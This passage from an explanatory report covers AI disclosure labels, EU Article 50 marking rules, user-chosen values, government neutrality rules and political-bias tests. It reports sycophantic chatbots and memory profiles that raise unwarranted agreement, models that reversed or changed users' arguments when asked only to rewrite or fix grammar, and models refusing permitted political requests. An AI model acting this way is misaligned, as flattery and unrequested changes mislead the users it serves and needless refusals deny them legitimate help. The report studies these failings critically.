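General warnings have nevertheless failed twice, since they did not reduce the shift in opinions in the autocomplete experiments either. In a third experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that answers in its own voice. The preregistered study had 2,610 participants, and its chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. One group saw no label, and the others saw a plain AI disclosure, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described the impact of sycophancy.

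The plain disclosure did not significantly change what people thought of the system. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in its morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. With a drop of 0.18, about 57% of unwarned people would trust the system's morality more than the average warned person does. The warnings neither made people feel less understood by the AI nor reduced its influence.

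### What readers do with an AI label

There is little sign so far that readers use an origin label to resist a text's arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference across political parties, ages and levels of education. An AI label without the word "expert" might have had more effect.

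*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults. An AI label made people rate a text as less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy it described, but had no statistically significant effect on their support for the policy.

Labels do more damage to trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI, because its use seemed less legitimate. The loss was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments were preregistered and had more than 3,000 participants in total, and trust fell whether or not participants had already suspected AI was involved.

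The results for news are similar. In one experiment described in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings of headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. In another experiment, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they rated them accurate and fair.

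The label seems to hurt the author more than the argument. That makes sense, because readers can assess the reasons for paying student-athletes no matter who lists them, but they have to guess how much care or honesty went into the writing. *LLM or Human?* cites a study in which people trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its author had used AI, but thought the author less qualified and less hard-working if they had. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises a caution that applies to all these results. Researchers almost always question readers afterwards, so they can't tell whether a label changed what readers perceived or only what they were willing to say.

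Telling people about an AI's lean can have a larger effect than labeling a text's origin. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, a warning about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the warning gave readers information about the AI's position, which an origin label doesn't.

### One label for opposite views

Readers who treat an "AI-generated" label as information about a text's values will often be wrong. GPT-4 rewrote an Indian man's objection to same-sex marriage as a case for equal rights, but a faithful rewrite that kept his objection would have carried the same label. A bigoted post that somebody wrote without help would have carried none. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a source label as supplying a category, not evidence about the text itself.

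The researchers who tested the headlines thought people took "AI-generated" to mean that an AI had produced everything without human supervision. A writer who had only asked an AI to make one paragraph smoother would then seem to have no opinion of their own.

The penalty also depends on what readers believe about the surrounding text. In an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people, attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Most websites now contain such a mixture, and a law that requires labels on only some AI text will keep it that way.

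### What Article 50 requires

The EU's AI Act has such a law in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties affect text:

1. A chatbot must identify itself as an automated system.
2. The provider, the company that supplies a generative system, must mark the system's output in a form that software can read and detect.
3. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system, must disclose that AI generated or altered a text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty falls away if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

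The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since given providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That period is now over. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, notes that the deployers' duties were not delayed. Breaking any of these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

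The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June, gives companies the practical details. Signing is voluntary, and more than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that in July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories have a further deadline of 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another.

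Under the code, the visible label consists mainly of the letters "AI", which a publisher can place near the headline or at the top of the text. The provider's mark is invisible. Plain text can't carry hidden data as an image file can, so the code requires a watermark in the words themselves. A common technique makes the model slightly favour certain words in a pattern that only a detector can find. Short passages contain too few of these words for the detector to count, and the code requires a watermark only in text longer than 200 tokens. William Fry points out that the Act itself has no exception based on length. Providers may also let only verified experts use the detector.

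Most writing assistance falls outside the duty to tell readers. GPT-4's rewritten comments on same-sex marriage had at most 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, so the code would not require a watermark. The Act exempts purely personal use of AI from the deployers' duties, so the man who posted such a comment would not have to label it. The platform would not have to label it either, because the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 do not treat a website that only hosts other people's text as a deployer. A newspaper could print an AI-drafted editorial about marriage without a label if an editor had reviewed it and taken responsibility for it.

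The marking duty comes closest to values in its exception for systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the meaning of the user's input. According to the Polish news report *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* ("From 2 December older AI generators must also mark content"), the guidelines, which are not binding, exempt spelling and grammar checks. But when Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku only to correct a student's grammar, it changed the reason for his conclusion. A provider could therefore believe that its grammar tool is exempt when the tool is changing people's arguments. Even if the provider marked the output, readers would learn only that AI was involved, not that it had changed the reason.

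The code says the visible label informs people about a text's artificial origin, and expressly not about "the trustworthiness of the content".

### Whether disclosure leaves speech alone

A label can affect how many people read a text, even though it leaves the writer's words unchanged. If readers are less willing to share a labelled headline, even a true one, fewer people will see it. Ranking a post lower has much the same effect.

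Labeling also harms some people more than others. When Weinberg accepts a model's sentence on his communication device, an "AI" label would encourage the listener to trust him less for using a tool that other speakers don't need. Among people who have a choice, those who hide their use of AI avoid this loss of trust, but they take a risk. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) warns that readers may credit a person with AI text and then think worse of them after learning that AI wrote it.

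These drawbacks would be easier to accept if disclosure protected people well. On current evidence, general warnings don't lead writers to edit more, and origin labels don't make readers harder to persuade.

Origin labels can still help readers who use comments to judge public opinion. A thousand posts against a new law show that many people oppose it if a thousand citizens wrote them, but not if one campaigner generated them all. Learning that a machine wrote the posts keeps a reader from misjudging public opinion, even if the posts still convince her that the law is bad. This is a good reason to label mass-produced text, but a much weaker reason to label a single citizen's AI-polished comment, which does express what that citizen thinks.

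### What a useful notice would contain

A notice is more likely to help if it tells people about the text in front of them and lets them act on it. For example, when a system rewrites a comment, a notice could read: "Your draft opposed legalisation. This version supports it and adds a reason about equal rights." A button beside the notice would restore the original. The writer could use both without knowing anything about AI in general.

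When a system answers in its own voice, users should be able to learn who made any rule that shaped the answer, how the rule changed the answer, and whether they can change the rule. In OpenAI's example, an assistant gives a distance in kilometres and mentions that it can't give miles, which covers most of this in one sentence. Such a notice is accurate only if a known rule caused the result. If the system leans one way because of its training, the company would instead have to measure and report the lean, perhaps like this: "In our September tests, 70 of 100 suggestions about the death penalty opposed it." (The figures are invented.) Customers of a firm that keeps its instructions confidential would get no explanation.

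None of the experiments described here tested notices as specific as these, and they might fail too.

Specific notices also need a system that detects changes correctly. The better of Röttger and colleagues' two reward models had an average error of about 6 points in predicting the stance that readers saw in a paragraph, more than the average exaggeration it would have to detect. A program that relied on this model would often warn about faithful paragraphs and miss exaggerated ones. Reversed positions and added reasons should be easier to detect, and they matter more to the writer.

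A writer who has to dismiss a false alarm on every email will soon stop reading the pop-ups, and will then miss the one warning that an opinion has been reversed. Warnings can also make people doubt things they should believe. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* cites research in which labelling a text as misinformation lowered trust in unrelated information as well. The warning about ChatGPT's political bias left more people believing an economic misconception.

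Labels may also weaken with familiarity. In the British experiment, the AI label lowered perceived accuracy less when the researchers had first drawn people's attention to the use of AI in writing. Companies would probably do better to warn people only about changes to a writer's position or reasons, and not about changes to spelling or word order.

### Rules that outsiders can check

Hardly anyone who uses an AI system to write an email will read its behaviour specification first, so publishing the specification does little to protect these users, and its value depends on other people reading it.

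Researchers can turn a published rule into a test. OpenAI measured how often its models comply with its specification. Because the specification is public, others can write their own test cases and dispute the result. Buyers can use published rules to choose a model. The maker of a communication device needs to know which words a model's filters block, and US government agencies now ask suppliers how their models are meant to behave.

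When a company publishes its system prompts, critics can follow changes to them, as they did with Grok's in July 2025. Publication did not prevent Grok's posts about Hitler, but it gave people something specific to question xAI about. The published prompts did not fully explain the posts, however, because xAI blamed outdated code.

Published rules are most useful with a dated record of changes, a list of the products they cover, and test results for each sensitive topic. Without the test results, a reader can't tell whether the model follows the rules.

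The rules also have to be specific enough for outsiders to tell when a company has broken them. If a company promises balance on questions where reasonable people disagree but doesn't name any, it can defend almost any answer by saying that the question was, or was not, one of them. A published list would let outsiders check the company's answers against its promise, though critics would argue about which questions belonged on it.

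## Letting users choose the values

If a company only discloses which values shaped a text, users who dislike those values must still accept them or go elsewhere. A setting lets users change the values. It also addresses the complaint that companies treat adults as unfit to judge for themselves, because users choose the values.

### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is an adjustable filter, which blocks text as strictly as the user chooses. It can only remove text, so a user who wants blunter arguments needs custom instructions, which are standing requests such as "Argue my side and leave out the rebuttal". The user writes them once, and the product adds them to the model's input in every new conversation. Custom instructions can express almost any value, but the model may follow them unevenly, and the company's own rules take priority.

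A persona is a ready-made character that the user picks from a menu. xAI added a "companion mode" to Grok in 2025, and Fortune (2025) describes one of its characters, Ani, as a highly sexualized anime persona. Picking a persona takes less effort than writing instructions, but the user gets all of its attitudes together, so someone who likes a persona's jokes may also get its opinions.

The fourth kind of control needs no effort from the user, because the system infers what they want from past use. An assistant with a memory condenses old conversations into a short profile and adds it to the model's input. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that Google's Gemini can also use a person's web search history, and that Meta's assistant tailors its answers using activity from Facebook and Instagram. Users may never learn which views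 the system has attributed to them.

### Adult settings and age checks in ChatGPT

In late 2026, ChatGPT has a setting called "Reduce sensitive content". OpenAI says that when it is on, the model may respond more cautiously to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. One switch covers all of these, so a novelist can't use it to allow bloodier fight scenes while still avoiding unhealthy diet tips. The listed topics don't include opinions, so someone who wants ChatGPT to argue more forcefully about the death penalty has to write instructions.

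Teenagers cannot turn this setting off themselves. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them in August 2026, after complaints that the chatbot had driven some users to suicide. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can change some settings and turn off the assistant's memory.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains how the company decides which users get the teen version. Software estimates a person's age from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. An adult mistaken for a teenager can keep the teen protections or verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID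 or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

OpenAI had planned to give adults more choice through an erotic "adult mode", which it announced in October 2025, delayed twice and shelved in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One difficulty was that the age check had taken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At that rate, it would have classed about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* says the company also reportedly had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content.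 If so, adding a menu option is not enough to undo behavior produced by training. The mode still had no launch date in September, when the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) ("ChatGPT considers allowing an adult content option") reviewed the delays.

### One question answered three ways

Before a company can offer a choice of values, it has to decide what counts as a good answer to a disputed question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent different values and perspectives.

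An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.) An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A *steerably pluralistic* model takes a question x and a chosen perspective a, and its answer faithfully reflects a. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some population would:

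P_model(answer | question) ≈ P_population(answer | question)

Suppose three people each ask a different kind of model whether assisted dying should be legal. The survey in the last row is invented.

| Form | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Supporters argue that dying adults should decide for themselves how much suffering to accept. Opponents argue that ending a life is wrong, or that old and disabled people would feel pressure to choose it. Others would allow it only in the last months of a terminal illness." |
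| Steerable, set to Catholic teaching | "No. Nobody may deliberately end an innocent life, including their own. A patient may refuse treatment that only prolongs dying, and should receive good palliative care." |
| Distributional, for a country where 60% say yes, 30% say no and 10% are undecided | "Yes" in about 60 of every 100 conversations, "No" in 30 and "I'm not sure" in 10 |

The distributional model is poorly suited to giving advice, because a person who asks once gets a single answer more or less at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for simulating a population, for instance to test a survey before running it. Someone must also choose which population the model represents, and an opinion that is common in that population will appear often even if it is harmful.

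Overton pluralism suits an assistant that speaks in its own voice to a stranger. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how much support an answer needs to count as reasonable. If the threshold is too low, the model presents fringe views as equal to serious ones, and if it is too high, the model leaves out minority views. Sorensen and colleagues suggested reporting how much support each answer has, though they doubted that the models of 2024 could do this well. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training one small model to give the range of reasonable answers, whereas an earlier system combined a main model with several others that each represented a community.

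User settings mostly depend on the steerable form, and people can easily mistake a changed answer for a faithful one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, emphasizes this distinction. A model set to Catholic teaching might mention God in every answer and still get the doctrine on refusing treatment wrong. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe. Many Catholics, for example, disagree with their church about assisted dying. A better test would be to ask people who hold a view whether they recognise it in the answer.

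Training can also make a model less responsive to the setting. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current methods of instruction training make models worse at adopting people's subjective judgments and at matching a population's answers. Base models did both better but followed instructions poorly. Sorensen's alternative, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on more than 40 datasets that require it to work out and imitate many different patterns of answers. It improved both steering and instruction-following.

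### How Claude already adapted to its users

People get different values from an assistant even if they never change its settings. In the largest study of this, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended heavily on interpretation.

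To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person to read the conversations. They prompted it to name the values that seemed to guide Claude's side of each conversation, whether stated or implied. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". The model recorded users' values only when they stated them outright. This produced 3,307 distinct values for Claude and 2,483 for its users. Claude's most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

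The model also classified how Claude responded to each user's values. The published percentages are shares of all 308,210 conversations, and the last column gives them recalculated as shares of the 64.3% in which there were values to respond to.

| Claude's response | All conversations | Where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
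| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude supported users' values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Reframing, in which Claude acknowledged a concern but offered another way to see it, was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance typically came when users wanted harmful or explicit content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking". In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had stated a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether doing so serves users well or merely flatters them.

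Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model as the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but checking a suggested label is easier than choosing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 91% of the conversations, and Anthropic has since replaced it, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude today. The list of values will probably stay relevant longer because it came from real requests to an assistant.

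### Agreement nobody asked for

If an assistant supports most of what its users value, learning more about them might make it agree too readily. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta with 3,298 messages written for invented people and designed to draw a model into agreement. They counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, first with the message alone and then with a one-paragraph profile of the invented person placed before it.

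The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were reacting to the match between the profile and the message. Even without profiles, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages whose writers seemed open to it.

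Jain and colleagues found something similar with real users. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without a memory profile of what the chatbot had learned. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. The students also rated two of the models' explanations of political topics. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations reflected the student's views more, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

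*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that a few demographic details made a Qwen model substantially more open to a user's opinion in a debate, so a full profile may not be needed to produce this effect.

These studies measured the models' answers, not whether users became surer of their views, which is the harm that critics of personalisation fear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also treated claims based on faith or values separately from claims that evidence can refute, so their result mainly concerns an assistant that leaves mistakes uncorrected. It is harder to say whether explaining politics to a conservative in conservative terms is wrong. It seems fine if she chose that viewpoint from a menu and can switch it off. If the system guessed it from her old conversations, she may take a slanted explanation for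 a neutral one, and she has lost the control that a setting would have given her.

### People who never touch the setting

Letting users choose the values also does not protect the people they write to or about. If someone turns off a filter and drafts insults about a classmate, the classmate has no control over that setting. Personal control works well for resolving disputes between a user and a company over what the user may read, but much less well when the text goes to somebody else.

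The company still decides how far users can adjust each control. Sorensen and colleagues accept this, and want models that users can steer to many perspectives "within an acceptable range". Adults who wanted the adult mode had no say in setting that range when OpenAI shelved it, reportedly because of objections from its staff, advisers and investors.

Users who don't change an assistant's settings get the default values, so a company that offers choices still has to defend its defaults. There seem to be no public figures on how many people change these settings, but many probably won't. Most participants in the autocomplete experiments never noticed the bias, so they would have had no reason to look for a setting to change it.

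### Personalisation within limits

Several researchers want to keep personalisation but restrict where it applies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an assistant should summarise profiles differently, or withhold them when a task calls for factual correction or justified disagreement. Applied to someone who has chosen Catholic teaching as a viewpoint, the rule might work like this:

| Request | Should the chosen viewpoint apply? |
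|---|---|
| "Finish my letter to the newspaper against assisted dying." | Yes, because the letter speaks for the user |
| "What should I think about assisted dying?" | Partly. The assistant can explain the Catholic view and say that others disagree |
| "How many people used the assisted dying law last year?" | No, because the number is the same for everyone |
| "My sister supports it and I called her a murderer. Was that fair?" | No, because the user needs an honest opinion |

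None of these studies tested such a rule in a working product, and an assistant would sometimes misclassify a request. But the small effects in Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.1 suggest that a model can have information about a user without agreeing with everything the user says. Developers can check for excessive agreement before release. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memories, includes exaggerated value claims based on a user's profile to see whether the assistant agrees.

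The profile itself could be readable to the user. In Sorensen's dissertation, a model summarised in ordinary words the values behind a person's past judgments. These summaries kept more than 70% of the information that the judgments provided for predicting new ones. A user could correct a sentence such as "puts family loyalty above honesty", which is hardly possible with a score hidden in a database.

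Limits can also differ between products. Fiannaca and colleagues propose that model developers let the firms that build on their models adjust the safety filter. A firm with a public chatbot could keep the filter strict, while the maker of a communication device could let its users adjust it themselves.

### Proving who you are

A company might want to unlock a permissive setting only for people who can show that they need it. On a communication device, that would bring back the loss of privacy that Fiannaca and colleagues object to. They also think such checks would be impractical, and they point to a similar problem with head-mounted cameras. In earlier research, onlookers found these cameras more acceptable when the wearer appeared to be blind, with dark glasses and a white cane. A rule based on that reaction would force blind people to display their disability to strangers and would require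 an official definition of what a blind person looks like.

Demographic groups are a poor guide to people's values. When Sorensen grouped people by their value profiles, the groups predicted their judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A company that wants to know whether someone minds swearing therefore learns more by asking them than by inferring it from a group they belong to.

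Fiannaca and colleagues make a possible exception for simply defined groups, such as children under a certain age. Age is easier to define than disability, and protecting children is a stronger reason for a check than sparing listeners from swearing. But age checks also affect adults. ChatGPT guesses a person's age partly from what they talk about, and an adult it mistakes for a minor has to show a face or an identity document to an outside company to correct the guess. Persona's quick deletion of this data reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't help adults who are unwilling to identify themselves at all. This burden may be justified for sexual roleplay. It is much harder to justify for a choice of political viewpoint or a few swear words, which a company can leave to an ordinary setting.

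## Governments that require neutral or approved values

Governments have begun to make some decisions about values that companies would otherwise make. The United States wants the models its agencies buy to be politically neutral. China requires public chatbots to uphold values the state has named. In both countries, officials have to decide which answers comply.

### The American order and its exception

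*Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

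The order also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The first half of this exception clearly allows a model to write a speech against immigration if an official asks for one.

The second half probably means that a developer may build in a judgment if users can easily find out about it. The order supports this reading, because it lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specification or evaluation. A vendor might therefore be allowed to sell a model with an openly declared lean, but could not be sure, because the ban on manipulating answers in favour of dogmas has no such exception. The word "intentionally" also excludes any lean that a model picks up by accident from its training text.

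Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and his memorandum, M-26-04, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
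- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including the EU, China and American states.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Their contracts must make compliance a condition of payment, so that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays to remove the model. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

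These documents go to the agency, but the order's exception concerns what the end user can see. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise a dispute over school admissions won't know about a disclosure in the procurement file unless somebody passes it on. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, similarly complains that the public learns little about which models agencies use or how the agencies tested them. She also objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

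### The rule in a contract

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated May 8, contains a clause for them to put into contracts. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, but for now excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

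The clause is stricter than the order. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The letter's definitions repeat the exception for judgments that are readily accessible to the user, but the clause omits it, so a vendor could not comply just by disclosing a lean. The clause also forbids systematically favouring a viewpoint, even unintentionally. Contractors must test for bias and, at their own expense, correct any that the government finds.

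The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, started with even stricter terms and then retreated. According to the law firm Baker Botts, its March 2026 draft would have barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A second draft, in June, required models to be truthful and neutral without qualification. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports that a software trade group called this "infeasible", since language models are probabilistic and nobody can guarantee their accuracy. Contractors also faced possible penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, told NOTUS that the companies understood perfectly well what the contract meant, though he agreed that the government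 should look further into how to enforce it.

GSA issued its final clause on September 28, to take effect on October 19. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments and now requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

| | Executive order | Energy Department clause | GSA clause |
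|---|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Partisan or ideological judgments that developers build in on purpose | Default answers that favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint | No express ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| What it allows | Judgments the user prompted or can readily see | A perspective the user explicitly requested | Presumably, content the user asked for |
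| If the vendor fails | Termination, with removal costs charged to the vendor | Time to correct the fault, then withheld payment, suspension or termination | Suspension at any time, with removal costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" leaves officials a lot of discretion. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. She worried that the government could label content it dislikes as ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor.

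So far officials seem to have mostly used this discretion not to act. Hickok's organisation and others complained to Vought's office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing, among other things, its "white genocide" posts. She wrote that, as of late March, the administration had taken no action and was still expanding Grok's use. No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract under the neutrality rule since then. In February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and he called the company "woke", but NOTUS traces that dispute to Anthropic's request that the Pentagon not use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

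A rule can influence vendors even if it is never enforced. If a company can't tell which answers would lose it a contract, the safest course is to avoid displeasing whoever is in office. The rule may also affect ordinary users, because a company that changes a model for the government may not want to maintain a separate version for everyone else.

### Approved values in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, while the American order applies to what the government buys. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security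 assessment.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard, which later became a national standard, makes these duties measurable. A provider has to prepare at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Since the second set includes questions about China's political system and history, the model has to give acceptable answers about politics and can't refuse the subject altogether.

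Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. The gap remained when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that censored Chinese training text is not the only cause. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from companies' own caution. A company that fears an inspection may make its model refuse more questions than the rules require.

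The American and Chinese governments prefer different values, and the American government leaves companies freer to reject its terms. American vendors publicly criticized the draft contract terms and got many of them changed, and a company that dislikes the final terms can still sell to other customers. A Chinese company that won't uphold the approved values can't legally offer its chatbot to the public.

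### How companies test for neutrality

Neutrality is harder to test than loyalty to a list of values. Both the memorandum and the Energy Department mention prompt pairs, which are two requests that differ only in the political side they take. A tester might ask a model for a persuasive essay in favour of the death penalty, then for one against it, and compare the two on three points:

1. **Depth.** Are the arguments equally detailed and well supported?
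2. **Hedging.** Does one essay have more caveats or concede more to the other side?
3. **Refusal.** Did the model decline either request?

A model asked to argue each side of the death penalty debate might write six confident paragraphs for abolition but only three for the death penalty, the last of them about wrongful executions. This is unequal treatment, even though the model refused neither request. Testers have to report refusals separately from even-handedness, because a model that refused both requests would treat them equally but be useless.

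Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and judged Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, itself in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The gaps between the top four are too small to mean much, especially since one of the four was the judge. The models varied more in how often they acknowledged opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

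The test consisted of single requests, mostly about American politics, which limits what a buyer can infer from a high score. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of Anthropic's prompts but more than half of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks against restrictive governments.

OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, mostly measures answers in the system's own voice. The company wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, wording each topic five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the system's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

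OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. That figure counts all answers, including those to requests for recipes or code, which rarely involve politics. The share of biased answers among political conversations would be more informative.

Both companies wrote the questions, chose the standard and used their own models as judges. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most of the leading models, and they saw less when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

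Asking readers to judge slant avoids having a model judge its own maker's products, but it measures perceived slant. Readers may call an accurate answer slanted because they dislike the facts. Averages can also hide leanings on particular topics, as Aldahoul and Ibrahim found when models' partisan positions cancelled out. A model could therefore pass one of these tests and fail another, and the Energy Department's clause sets no passing score for any of them.

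### Impossible, but worth approximating

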